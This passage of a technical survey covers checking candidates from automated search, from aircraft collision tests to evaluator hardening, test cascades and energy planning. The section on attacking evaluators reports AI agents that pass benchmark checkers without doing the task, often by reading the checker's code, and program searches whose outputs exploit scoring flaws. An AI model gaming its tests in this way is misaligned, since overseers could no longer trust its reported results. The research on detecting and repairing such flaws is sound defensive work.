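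Other failures were more informative. In several encounters, three aircraft received conflicting messages about who should climb, and all ended up with the same instruction. The ACAS X team already knew this could happen and was working on it.

The researchers also ran a form of differential testing against TCAS, the system that ACAS X was to replace. They gave two simulators the same random seeds and rewarded the search for finding encounters that led to a near-collision under one system but not the other. Of 2,700 starting encounters, 10 led to near-collisions only with ACAS X and 22 only with TCAS. Some of the ACAS X failures happened because it gives its instructions later, which also reduces unnecessary alerts. Fixing these failures could therefore make the system worse in more common situations.

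Lee and colleagues cite a 2018 application of the same method to self-driving cars. Rewarding likely events matters there too, because otherwise the search could always produce a crash by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane too late for anyone to avoid it.

### Attacking the evaluator and repairing it

An adversarial verifier can also target the evaluator by searching for flawed candidates that pass. Each one it finds shows the designer a gap to fix, but the fix may leave other gaps or create new ones, so the verifier has to search again after each fix.

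Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated this process. They worked mainly on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents in which a program checks the result. They first moved each checking program into a separate environment that the agent couldn't modify, and copied in only the files it needed. GPT-5.6-Luna, a fairly weak model for its time, then acted as both attacker and fixer in a loop:

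1. The attacker reads the evaluator's code and makes up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. A judge model confirms that a successful attempt was cheating and not a real solution.
3. The fixer changes the evaluator, the agent's environment or the list of files to copy.
4. The change has to pass three gates. A review rejects it if it weakens a real check or alters the task. Known legitimate solutions must still pass. A model that hasn't seen the evaluator or a reference solution must then solve the task from scratch.
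5. If the change passes, the next attack targets the new version. If it fails, the fixer gets the reasons and tries again.

The loop stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if the attacks no longer work.

The researchers tested the results on 102 tasks with three stronger models, which had three attempts at each task. The attack rate in the table is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. The legitimate solve rate is the share of honest attempts that passed.

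| Model | Attacks without the evaluator's code, before and after | Attacks with the code, before and after | Legitimate solve rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.6%, 12.7% | 98.0%, 61.8% | 90.5%, 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3%, 17.6% | 100%, 71.6% | 93.1%, 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3%, 12.7% | 95.1%, 58.8% | 80.7%, 79.1% |

Attackers who could read the evaluator's code still succeeded on most tasks after the repairs. They did even better on two other benchmarks, breaking 76% to 91% of 53 KernelBench tasks and 83% to 87% of 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. These rates are for only three attempts, whereas an automated search may make thousands.

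The designer should therefore prevent the search from reading the evaluator's code, even after hardening it. Moving the evaluator to a separate environment greatly reduced the success of attackers who couldn't read the code. With Opus 5, their success fell from 87% of tasks to 47% before any repairs. The move made almost no difference against attackers who could read the code, who still broke 99% of tasks.

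The attacker inside the loop should see everything, including the evaluator's code. Opus 5 with access to the code succeeded in 91% of attempts after Zeng and colleagues ran the loop with the code hidden from the attacker, compared with 63% after the full loop.

### Repeated repair and one-off repair

Zeng and colleagues also tried collecting up to 15 successful attacks on each task before making a single repair. They started from the same isolated evaluators and used Opus 5, with access to the code, for the final attacks.

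| Method | Successful attacks, share of attempts | Legitimate solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, with the gates | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without the gates | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Full loop, after 2 rounds | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| Full loop, after 15 rounds | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The loop has an advantage over a one-off repair because some weaknesses become apparent only after a first fix. In one task, the first fix added new tests, but they still relied on code that a submission could influence. The one-off repair stopped there, and Opus 5 beat it in all three attempts. The loop found the remaining weakness and several others, and its final version withstood all three attempts.

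The two methods didn't have equal budgets, though. The full loop cost about $1.45 per task in model use, while the one-off repair cost about $0.24. The loop's first two rounds reduced successful attacks by 19 percentage points, and the next thirteen reduced them by only another 14.

The gates prevent the fixer from making the task harder to pass as a way of blocking attacks. Without any gates, the loop reduced successful attacks to 57.5%, but the legitimate solve rate fell to 71.2%. Removing only the replay of known solutions reduced the solve rate to 87.6%, and removing either of the other gates had no clear effect on it.

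The fresh solve still caught a mistake that the replay missed. On an image-classifier task, all 11 known solutions passed when replayed against a proposed repair, but a fresh solution failed because it needed a file that the repaired evaluator no longer accepted. The fixer restored the file and kept the new check.

A designer can also inspect the candidates instead of changing the evaluator. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a program search in which a second AI agent reads each candidate after scoring. If the agent decides that a candidate exploits the evaluator, the search can't use it as a starting point for others. The researchers found that more capable models produced such exploits more often. Inspection is simpler than repair, but the evaluator keeps its flaw, so the reviewer has to catch every candidate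 that exploits it.

### New tests that are wrong

Language models can write new tests quickly, but many of those tests are wrong. Rajan's audit found SWE-bench tasks that accept incorrect patches. To try to repair 11 of these tasks, Rajan used one model to write tests that would block the incorrect patches and another to judge whether the tests would work. The second model rated 10 of the 11 tasks as fixed.

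Rajan then ran a sample of eight tests that the judge had approved. Only one worked as intended. Six failed on the correct solution, and the last couldn't run in the project's test file. One of the six expected a function to decode special characters when its purpose is to encode them. The judge had reasoned about what each test was meant to check and missed the faults in the tests themselves.

Rajan therefore added a step that ran every new test on the correct solution before sending the test to the judge. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the correct solution failed 65 (62%). If tests are wrong independently at that rate, the chance that five new tests are all sound is less than 1%, and one bad test is enough to reject every correct program. The step also reduced spending on models from $5.57 to $3.60, probably because fewer tests reached the judge.

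With retries, 9 of the 11 tasks counted as repaired, but only 3 would have if Rajan had discarded the broken tests without replacing them. The result was the same whether the prompt asked for tests of different properties or just for more tests, although 11 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit from asking for variety.

Even the count of 9 repairs was too high, because the judge still decided whether each new test would block the incorrect patch. In the November 2026 revision, about half of the judge's verdicts that Rajan could check were wrong, and running the tests confirmed at most two of eight repairs. No valid test could have blocked the patches targeted by two of the six broken tests in the earlier sample, because those patches turned out to be copies of the correct fix.

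The reference solution should pass a new test and the flawed candidate should fail it, and the designer should run the test on both. Where possible, the designer should also check that several correct solutions written in different ways pass, because a test can reject correct solutions that lack some incidental feature of the reference solution.

### Training a model to write tests

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to meet both requirements. In the first stage, a model earned a reward for any new test that agreed with a known correct solution. Such tests can be trivial, so in the second stage an incorrect program that the model had recently written also had to fail the test.

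The order matters because a weak model almost never writes a test that meets both conditions. If it started with the second stage, it would have hardly any rewards to learn from. Training moved to the second stage once about 75% of the model's tests were sound.

They then used the tests to choose among several programs by picking the one that passed the most. This rule can tolerate some wrong tests. Let α be the chance that a test is wrong about the correct solution, and δ the chance that a test is sound and exposes a given incorrect program. With N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests, the chance of picking an incorrect program is at most

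(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)²/2),

provided that δ is larger than α.

With 16 programs, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.25, about 290 tests are enough to keep this chance below 5%. If α rises to 0.15, it takes about 1,140 tests. At the defect rate in Rajan's experiment, α would be 0.62. Since δ counts only sound tests, it could be at most 0.38, so the formula would offer no guarantee however many tests the model wrote. The formula also assumes the tests are independent, and tests from one model may well miss the same flaws.

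Training improved both the programs and the tests. On TACO, a set of programming problems, the larger of the two models originally solved 14.4% of problems with a single program and 18.7% when it wrote 16 programs and used its own tests to choose among them. After training, these figures rose to 24.1% and 35.4%. Using a separate model to rate the programs had worked better than using the tests before training (24.9% compared with 18.7%), but it worked less well afterward (31.1% compared with 35.4%).

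## Ordering cheap and expensive checks

A search that proposes thousands of candidates can rarely run every stress test, adversarial search and slow simulation on all of them. Engineers usually arrange the checks in a cascade, which runs the quick checks first and sends only the candidates that pass to the slower ones. Later checks tend to have higher fidelity, meaning they reproduce the true target more closely. In robotics and chemistry, the last stage is often a physical trial.

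### What a cascade costs

Suppose N candidates enter a cascade of three checks. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the cost of running each check on one candidate, and let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of candidates that survive the first two. All N candidates take the first check, s₁N take the second and s₁s₂N take the third, so the total cost is

N(c₁ + s₁c₂ + s₁s₂c₃).

In an invented example, 10,000 candidates enter a series of three checks that take 1, 20 and 1,000 units of work per candidate. The first check passes 12% of the candidates and the second passes 10% of those, so 1,200 candidates reach the second check and 120 reach the third. The checks take 10,000, 24,000 and 120,000 units, or 154,000 in total. Running the third check on every candidate would take 10 million units, about 65 times as much.

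Most of the money still goes to the last stage. Making the first check free would save only 10,000, while halving the share of candidates that pass the second check would save 60,000.

The cheapest check doesn't always belong at the front. Check A should come before check B if

c_A/(1 − s_A) < c_B/(1 − s_B),

which compares what each check costs per candidate it rejects. A check that costs 1 and rejects 5% of candidates costs 20 per rejection. One that costs 5 and rejects half of them costs only 10 per rejection, so it should go first. This rule assumes that each check rejects the same share of candidates in either position, which is wrong if both checks catch the same flaws.

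Designers can often approximate a check that takes a lot of compute with one that takes less. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) describes three ways to do this for a simulation. Engineers can simplify it, for example by using a coarser grid or stopping the calculation early. They can compress its equations into a few variables that keep the main behaviour. Or they can fit a statistical model to its past results, which works even if they don't know how the simulation produces them.

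### Cascades in program search

AlphaEvolve, a system that rewrites programs to search for mathematical objects, can test them in an optional cascade (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies sets of tests of increasing difficulty, and a program moves on to the next set only if it does well enough on all the earlier ones. Each new program also gets a small-scale run first, to catch faulty code. Screening out weak programs early can save a lot of computing, because a full evaluation may take around 100 hours of computing per program.

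Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three gates, each of which a program must pass to reach the next. The first checks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program's main code. The second runs the program to verify it, and the third measures its performance.

The evaluator itself also needs a quick check, since a full search can take days. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments. Some evolved programs had scored higher by exploiting flaws in the evaluator, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data. The researchers therefore built a trial stage before the search, in which users run the evaluator once in isolation and an AI agent looks for known weaknesses.

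Poudel and colleagues used a cascade to search for programs that trim a language model's working memory. The first stage ran each program on 2% of a benchmark, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Programs that scored at least 45 moved to a second stage, which used 5% or 10% of the same benchmark and took 300 to 450 seconds. About 12% of programs survived, and the paper estimates that the cascade reduced computing about eightfold.

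The estimated eightfold saving seems too high. It is roughly 1/0.12, which leaves out the time spent on the first stage. With the midpoints of the two time ranges, the cascade takes 75 + 0.12 × 375 = 120 seconds per program, compared with 375 seconds for the second stage alone, so the saving is about threefold. It could not exceed fivefold at any pass rate, because the second stage takes only five times as long as the first. Elsewhere the paper gives a first-stage pass rate of 30% to 40%, which would make the saving twofold or less.

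The second stage also had the same blind spot as the first, so the program that kept the whole memory passed both.

### Sound candidates lost at an early stage

Later checks can catch a flawed candidate that an early check missed, but they can't recover a sound one that it rejected. If three stages each independently reject 5% of sound candidates, only 86% of the sound ones pass all three. The loss is worse in an evolutionary search, which builds new candidates from the survivors, because rejecting a sound candidate also loses everything the search might have built from it.

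An early gate can bias a whole search. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that generate quantum error-correcting codes, which protect information in a quantum computer. Their first gate tested each program on two small grids and discarded about 30%. Both grids had a first dimension divisible by three, so the gate may have favoured programs that rely on this. All the evolved programs later failed on two larger grids, 16 by 9 and 18 by 8. The researchers think the gate may be partly responsible, although 18 is also divisible by three.

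The designer can measure such losses by sending a few randomly chosen rejects straight to the last check. In the invented cascade, the first check rejects 8,800 candidates. Sending 50 of them to the last check adds 50,000 to the original budget, an increase of about a third. If one of the 50 is sound, the best estimate is that 2% of the rejects, or 176 candidates, were sound. If the cascade found only 60 sound candidates, then by this estimate the first check lost nearly three times as many.

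This estimate is very rough. If one of the 50 sampled rejects is sound, the total number of sound candidates among all the rejects could be anywhere from about 5 to about 940. Even if none of the 50 is sound, there could still be about 500. The designer can get a better estimate by pooling results from several searches that use the same first check, or by sampling near misses more heavily and giving each one less weight, as in the formula for estimating a failure rate from an adversarial search.

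Loosening the first gate is a simple way to reduce the loss. If it passed 24% of candidates instead of 12%, and the extra candidates passed the second check at the same rate, the cascade would cost 298,000. That is nearly double the cost at 12%, but only 3% of the cost of running the last check on every candidate.

*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which searches for new reinforcement-learning algorithms, uses a more flexible gate. It tests algorithms at three levels: 50,000 training steps with one random seed, 200,000 steps with two seeds, and a million steps with three. The last level takes 4 to 10 hours on a GPU. To decide which algorithms move up from the first level, it compares their scores with the current leader's score at that level, so it doesn't compare short training runs with long ones. The best algorithm in each round moves up even if it fails the gate, as long as the quota for the second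 level has not run out.

The gate can also return a graded score. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises reporting the share of tests passed, because a program that passes four tests out of five is closer to correct than one that passes none. A hard gate gives a search little information when every candidate scores far below it. In one experiment by Poudel and colleagues, the best program from 500 rounds of evolution scored 6.2, well short of the 45-point gate. The researchers attribute this to the starting program, which was too different from any good program for small edits to turn it into one, so a softer gate might not have helped.

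### Predicting expensive results from cheap ones

A cascade uses each cheap score once, to accept or reject a candidate. Multi-fidelity modelling also uses the cheap scores to predict expensive results. A common model is

f_high(x) = a × f_low(x) + d(x),

where f_low(x) and f_high(x) are the cheap and expensive results for candidate x, a is a scale factor and d(x) is a correction. The model learns a and d(x) from candidates that have both results.

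Suppose a simulation predicts yields of 50, 60 and 70 for three chemical recipes, and the laboratory measures 43, 51 and 59. Multiplying each prediction by a = 0.8 and adding a constant correction of 3 gives the measured yield, so a fourth recipe with a simulated yield of 80 should give about 67 in the laboratory. The correction usually varies between candidates, so the model also estimates the uncertainty in each corrected yield, which is smaller for candidates similar to those already measured in the laboratory. If the correction varies smoothly, the model needs few laboratory measurements to learn it.

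The expensive check is still necessary. Peherstorfer and colleagues point out that replacing it entirely with a cheap model is faster but in most cases leaves the accuracy of the final result unknown.

Bayesian optimization uses a model like this to choose what to test next. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, describe the basic loop:

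1. Fit a model to the results so far.
2. Use it to estimate how useful a test of each possible candidate would be.
3. Test the most useful one.
4. Add the result to the data and repeat.

A popular measure of usefulness is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting zero if it falls short. Suppose the best yield so far is 70. The model predicts 71 for recipe P, with a standard deviation of 1, and 66 for recipe Q, with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is 1.1 for P and 2.3 for Q. Q is the better test because it is more likely than P to give a yield far above 70.

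When there is also a cheap source of results, the search has to choose both a candidate and a source. Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, use a version of expected improvement that gives each pair the score

expected improvement × correlation ÷ relative cost.

The correlation is between the source's result and the expensive test's result for the same candidate. The expensive test itself has a correlation of 1 and a relative cost of 1, so running it on recipe Q scores 2.3. A simulation of Q with a correlation of 0.9 and a relative cost of 0.1 scores 20.7, so the search would run the simulation first.

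The same study also tries an information-based rule, which scores a test by its estimated reduction in uncertainty about the best achievable result, divided by the resources the test uses. Both rules replace the scale-and-correction formula with a model that takes fidelity as an extra input and learns how closely the two sources agree.

### Savings on three chemistry problems

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues compared these searches with ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses only the expensive source. They measured how much an ordinary search improved on its starting point and set the target at 90% of that improvement. The saving is the fraction of the ordinary search's budget that the multi-fidelity search did not need to reach the target. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

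The problems were to find the porous material that best separates xenon from krypton, the molecule with the best solvation energy (the energy change when it dissolves), and the molecule whose electrons shift most in an electric field. In the table, the cost ratio is the cost of a cheap result divided by the cost of an expensive one. R² is the share of variation in the expensive results that the cheap results explain in a straight-line fit. The savings are for whichever of the two selection rules did better.

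| Problem | Cheap source | Expensive source | Cost ratio | R² | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas separation, 608 materials | 15-minute calculation | 230-minute simulation | 0.065 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Solvation energy, 641 molecules | Molecular simulation | Laboratory measurement | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Polarizability, 1,134 molecules | Quantum calculation | Laboratory measurement | 0.167 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

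The researchers then made the cheap source worse on the polarizability problem, raising the cost ratio to 0.5 and lowering R² to 0.49. The saving fell from 0.56 to 0.07 with the information rule and to −1 with expected improvement. They assign −1 when a search never reaches the target, so the expected-improvement searches apparently never reached it.

The scoring formula may help explain this failure. For a given candidate, it ranks the cheap source higher whenever the correlation is greater than the relative cost. An R² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, which is still above the relative cost of 0.5, so the search could keep choosing the cheap source even when its results provided little information.

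The experiment changed cost and R² together, so it can't show which had the larger effect. The team varied them separately on two artificial test functions and found that both mattered. With a cost ratio of 0.1 and R² above 0.9, the best savings on the two functions were 0.53 and 0.33. With a cost ratio of 0.5 and R² below 0.75, they were −0.07 and −0.11. A cheap source uncorrelated with the expensive one always made the search worse.

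The savings also depended on the target. On the artificial functions, they were positive when the target was 90% of the ordinary search's improvement but negative when it was 100%. A multi-fidelity search can therefore find good candidates sooner but take longer to find the best ones.

As a rule of thumb, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues suggest using a cheap source if its cost ratio is below 0.1 and its R² is above 0.8. The evidence for these limits is thin, coming mainly from two artificial functions and three chemistry problems, each tested with one kind of model and two selection rules. The polarizability search saved more than half of its budget with a cost ratio of 0.167, well above the suggested limit. In chemistry, the team tested no cost ratios between that success and the failure at 0.5, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range.

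R² is also hard to know before the search starts. The researchers calculated it from 100 candidates with both cheap and expensive results, but their searches had budgets equivalent to only 30 or 50 expensive results. They suggest estimating it from the first few results instead, which would be much less precise. With ten pairs of results and a measured R² of 0.81, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.95.

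### Why cheap scores are less reliable among the best candidates

An R² measured on candidates from the whole space can also overstate how useful the cheap score is for the search. The search mostly has to compare good candidates with each other, and the cheap score is usually worse at this than at separating good candidates from bad ones.

This follows from the smaller spread of scores near the top. Let X be the cheap score and Y the expensive one, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be their correlation. Then

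Y = rX + √(1 − r²) × Z,

where Z is random variation unrelated to X. Selecting the candidates with the highest X reduces the spread of X but leaves the spread of Z unchanged. If v is the variance of X among the selected candidates, the covariance of X and Y is rv and the variance of Y is r²v + 1 − r². The correlation among the selected candidates is therefore

r√v / √(r²v + 1 − r²).

The top tenth of a standard normal distribution starts at t = 1.282. The average score in that tenth is m = 1.755, which is the height of the normal curve at t, divided by 0.1. The variance within the tenth is v = 1 + tm − m², or about 0.169. With r = 0.9, the formula gives a correlation of 0.370/0.572, or about 0.65. In the top hundredth, v is about 0.097 and the correlation falls to 0.54.

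The rule of thumb looks weaker because, if scores are normally distributed, an R² of 0.8 over the whole space falls to about 0.4 among the top tenth of candidates by the cheap score. Real scores are rarely exactly normal, so the designer should measure the correlation directly by running the expensive check on a random sample of the leading candidates.

A cheap score with this weakness can still make a good first gate, because it is much better for discarding weak candidates than for choosing among finalists. With an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping the top tenth by the cheap score loses only about 1% of the candidates that are truly in the top hundredth, while keeping just the top hundredth loses nearly half of them.

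### Exact checks and proofs as the last stage

In mathematics, the last stage can be exact. Sampling a function at a thousand points can miss a dip below zero between two of them. If the function is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, a standard procedure called Sturm's theorem counts exactly how often it crosses or touches zero in an interval. This settles the question for the whole interval, without rounding error.

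The search for quantum codes by Cruz-Benito and colleagues shows how much an exact check can change the results. A code's quality depends largely on its distance, the smallest number of quantum bits that errors must affect to corrupt the stored information undetected. The quick check searched at random for small undetectable errors and reported the size of the smallest one it found, so it could overstate a code's distance but never understate it.

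The fast check took 30 to 60 seconds per program, and a single program could generate many codes. The exact check used integer programming, which can prove that no smaller error exists, and took about ten minutes per code. The team screened about 200,000 codes and ran the exact check on only about 400. At ten minutes each, those 400 checks would take about 67 hours of computing, while checking all 200,000 codes would take nearly four years.

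In the first three of the five searches, only the low-compute check guided the evolution. The team later found that this check had overstated some distances by up to 12 times. The evolution initially converged on a family of codes that is almost useless because its distance is always 2. For one such code, the check gave a distance of up to 14 even after 1.5 million random trials, while the exact check gave the correct distance in under a second. The team then added the exact check to the last two searches, but only for the leading candidates.

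Exact checks can vary widely in how long they take. Finding a small error in a bad code took less than a second, but proving that one of the best codes had a distance of 12 took 80 minutes. A designer could run the exact check early with a limit of a few seconds to catch the worst codes, and save the full run for the finalists. Even a long run may not finish. When the team gave the solver more time on 149 codes from the last search, it established the exact distance for 63 of them and lowered the estimates for 33.

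A search can also use a faster version of an exact check, as long as the original check confirms the final results. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve to find small networks that serve as building blocks in proofs about how hard certain problems are. AlphaEvolve also made the program that verified these networks 10,000 times faster. The team rechecked the final networks with the original brute-force program, so a mistake in the faster one could not have affected the published theorems.

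A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, and a computer can check every step. Georgiev and colleagues used formal proof as the last stage for one family of geometric constructions. AlphaEvolve found a pattern, a second AI system wrote a proof that it worked, and a third translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. This succeeded in three dimensions, but the proof for four dimensions was too difficult for the translating system they had in 2025, so the researchers checked it by hand.

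For software, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, combine tests and proofs to check GPU programs. The RESOLVE method avoids the rounding tolerance of ordinary tests by comparing a new program with a trusted reference in three stages:

1. It runs the program repeatedly while delaying some of its memory operations. If the output changes by even one bit, the result depends on timing.
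2. AI agents rewrite the program and the reference in simpler forms with fewer operations running in parallel. The method accepts a rewrite only if its output matches the original's exactly in every test.
3. Agents translate both simple versions into a language for formal proofs. They write a specification from the reference alone and prove that both versions meet it.

The agents can make mistakes in the rewrites and proofs, but the exact comparisons and the proof checker determine which are accepted. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues tested the method on KernelBench programs that had all passed the benchmark's own tests, and found two that were wrong. They also examined three much larger programs, each running an entire AI model, and found four previously unreported problems, including two clear bugs.

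The guarantee is incomplete because only tests connect the original program to the simpler version in the proof, so a difference that appears only on untested inputs could go unnoticed. The method can also reject a correct program whose rounding legitimately varies from run to run, although only one of the 100 KernelBench programs used an operation that causes this. Because the proof treats numbers as exact, it doesn't bound rounding error, so a program that passes still needs numerical tests.

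## Collecting varied candidates with near-equal scores

A cascade usually leaves a few finalists for the last and most resource-intensive check, and these may all be versions of one design. Many searches create new candidates by making small changes to the current leader. Most of these changes barely affect the score, so near-copies of the leader fill the top ten and push out different designs that score slightly lower.

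Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025) prove in *Diversity By Design* that a search that perfectly maximizes the average score of its proposals will propose only the top-scoring designs. In practice, a search may not find all of those. On a test function with three equally high peaks, a standard Bayesian optimizer clustered its proposals around one peak.

Near-copies tend to share flaws, so checking ten of them may be little better than checking one. Suppose each design idea has a 30% chance of being sound, and all copies of an idea succeed or fail together. Ten finalists copied from one idea then have a 30% chance of including a sound one, while ten unrelated ideas have a 97% chance. Even if each unrelated idea had only a 15% chance of being sound, there would be an 80% chance that at least one of the ten was.

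Picking at random from the tied candidates doesn't add much variety. Suppose 1,000 candidates tie, and 910 are versions of one idea while the other 90 are split evenly among nine other ideas. Ten random picks will include only about two ideas on average, so the designer has to look for variety deliberately.

### The best candidate in every cell

Quality-diversity search returns many good candidates that differ in chosen features. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple and popular version called MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a score and a few behaviour descriptors, which are the measured features by which the search counts candidates as different. For a robot, the score might be its speed and the descriptors its height and weight. Dividing each descriptor's range into intervals gives a grid of cells. The search then has five steps:

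1. Generate some random candidates and measure their scores and descriptors. Put each one in the cell that matches its descriptors, keeping only the best in each cell.
2. Pick a stored candidate at random and make a changed copy.
3. Measure the copy's score and descriptors to find its cell.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if it beats the occupant. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

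In an invented example with four cells, the candidates are walking gaits, the score is speed in centimetres per second, and the descriptors are how much the robot bounces and how much it tilts. The search starts with three random gaits and then makes four changed copies.

| Gait | Copied from | Bounce | Tilt | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | Low | Low | 10 | Stored |
| B | Random | Low | Low | 7 | Discarded, slower than A |
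| C | Random | High | Low | 6 | Stored |
| D | C | High | High | 4 | Stored in an empty cell |
| E | A | Low | Low | 9 | Discarded, slower than A |
| F | D | High | Low | 11 | Replaces C |
| G | F | Low | High | 8 | Stored in an empty cell |

The final grid contains A, D, F and G. D was the slowest gait of all, but it led to F, the fastest. A search that kept only the fastest gait so far would have discarded D and might never have found F.

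MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate in each cell even when it is poor, so the designer still has to filter the results by score. If a gait must be at least 70% as fast as the best one, the cutoff is 7.7 and only A, F and G remain.

Mouret and Clune give two reasons a cell may stay empty: no possible candidate has that combination of features, or the search failed to find one. An empty cell therefore does not prove that a design is impossible.

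The number of cells grows quickly with the number of descriptors. With ten intervals each, two descriptors give 100 cells and six give a million. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, describe ways to avoid this, such as dividing the space into a fixed number of regions or storing any candidate that is far enough from the others. They judge a collection by how much of the descriptor space it covers, how evenly it covers it and how good its candidates are. Such a collection can, for example, give a damaged robot other gaits to try.

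MAP-Elites can take millions of evaluations. For cases where each evaluation is slow, *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) presents a variant that uses a statistical model of the score to reduce the number needed.

### Plans within a few percent of the least cost

Energy planners' models usually find the cheapest mix of power plants, storage and transmission lines that meets demand. But that plan may be impossible to build for reasons the model leaves out, such as local opposition to wind turbines. Planners therefore use a method called "modelling to generate alternatives" to look for other plans that cost nearly as little.

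Let f(x) be the cost of plan x and f* the least possible cost. The planner chooses an acceptable extra share e and adds the constraint

f(x) ≤ (1 + e) × f*.

Cost is now a limit instead of the objective. The planner gives each technology i a weight wᵢ and minimizes the weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the amount of that technology in the plan. Rerunning the model with different weights gives a different plan within the same cost limit.

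In an invented example, a region needs 10 units of electricity. A unit costs 10 from wind, 11 from solar and 20 from biomass. The cheapest plan uses only wind and costs 100. With e = 5%, a plan can cost at most 105. Replacing a unit of wind with solar adds 1 to the cost, so solar can supply up to 5 units. Replacing a unit of wind with biomass adds 10, so biomass can supply at most half a unit.

Every near-optimal plan therefore contains at least 5 units of wind, and none contains a whole unit of biomass. Planners call these findings must-haves and must-avoids. Solar can range from 0 to 5 units, but 5 units of solar leave no money for biomass. Each range describes one technology, so the ranges don't show which combinations are affordable.

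*The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) applies this method to Europe's electricity system, divided into 100 regions. It minimizes and maximizes each group of technologies under several cost limits. These are some of its results for a system with no greenhouse gas emissions.

| Extra cost allowed | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Changing onshore wind capacity by about 200 GW in either direction |
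| 1% | Building a third less solar |
| 4% | Building no onshore wind |
| 7.5% | Building no offshore wind |
| 10% | Building no solar |

Every plan within 10% of the least cost needed at least 500 GW of wind (of either kind or both), some hydrogen storage and some new transmission capacity, but batteries were optional. Finding the extremes in the main experiment took about 2,500 hours of computing, an average of 6.5 hours for each of the 384 plans.

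Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025), in *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, give an example of a must-avoid. They modelled producing hydrogen in Morocco and transporting it to Belgium, either as hydrogen or converted into another chemical. When the chemical was methanol, no plan within 10% of the least cost had more than about 10 GW of wind power. Methanol plants need a steady supply of power and hydrogen, which is difficult to provide with wind.

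### How much the usual methods miss

The results depend on how the planner chooses the weights. The oldest method, Hop-Skip-Jump, weights each technology by the number of earlier plans that used it. In the example with three sources, the first plan uses only wind, so the next run minimizes wind and returns 5 units of wind and 5 of solar. After that, wind has a weight of 2, solar 1 and biomass 0, but the same plan still has the lowest weighted sum. The method returns it nine times in a row before biomass becomes competitive.

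*ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) introduces a method that measures how much remains unexplored. The method tracks two regions. The inner region contains the plans found so far and all mixtures of them, and the outer region contains everything not yet ruled out. At each step, the method takes the point in the outer region farthest from the inner one and runs the energy model to find the affordable plan nearest to it. Adding this plan enlarges the inner region, and if the point itself was unaffordable, the method also removes part of the outer region. The greatest remaining distance between the regions is the largest possible error in any one technology's capacity.

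They compared ORACLE with five common methods on a model of Switzerland in 2050, varying the capacities of six electricity technologies. ORACLE reduced the possible error to 1 GW in 30 runs and to 0.1 GW in 144. None of the others reached 1 GW in 200 runs. Three reached about 4.5 GW, while Hop-Skip-Jump hardly improved. One affordable plan that ORACLE found had moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas. The closest plan from a method that minimizes and maximizes each technology had a lot of wind and no solar.

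This example makes that method look worse than it is, because it counts only the individual plans the method returned. In a model like this one, any mixture of two affordable plans is also affordable. For the three better methods, the region of mixtures was similar in volume to ORACLE's, although it left out some plans. Planners who use these methods should therefore examine mixtures as well as the individual plans. Hop-Skip-Jump's region was much smaller, so mixing its plans would not have helped much.

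ORACLE requires a model in which mixtures of valid plans are also valid, so it can't handle power plants that come only in fixed sizes. Its search for the farthest point can also become slow when it takes many plans to describe the region.

### Britain's actual electricity system

*Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) compared least-cost plans with how Britain's electricity system developed between 1990 and 2014. The model used historical demand and, where available, historical costs. The real system cost 9% to 23% more than the cheapest plan, depending on the assumptions.

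Some of the difference came from policy. The government wanted new companies to compete with the established coal and nuclear generators, which encouraged a rapid expansion of gas power. Later climate policies, which the model left out, led to more renewable energy. Some of the difference also came from hindsight, because the model used data on gas prices rising after 2000 and demand falling after 2008, which investors could not have had.

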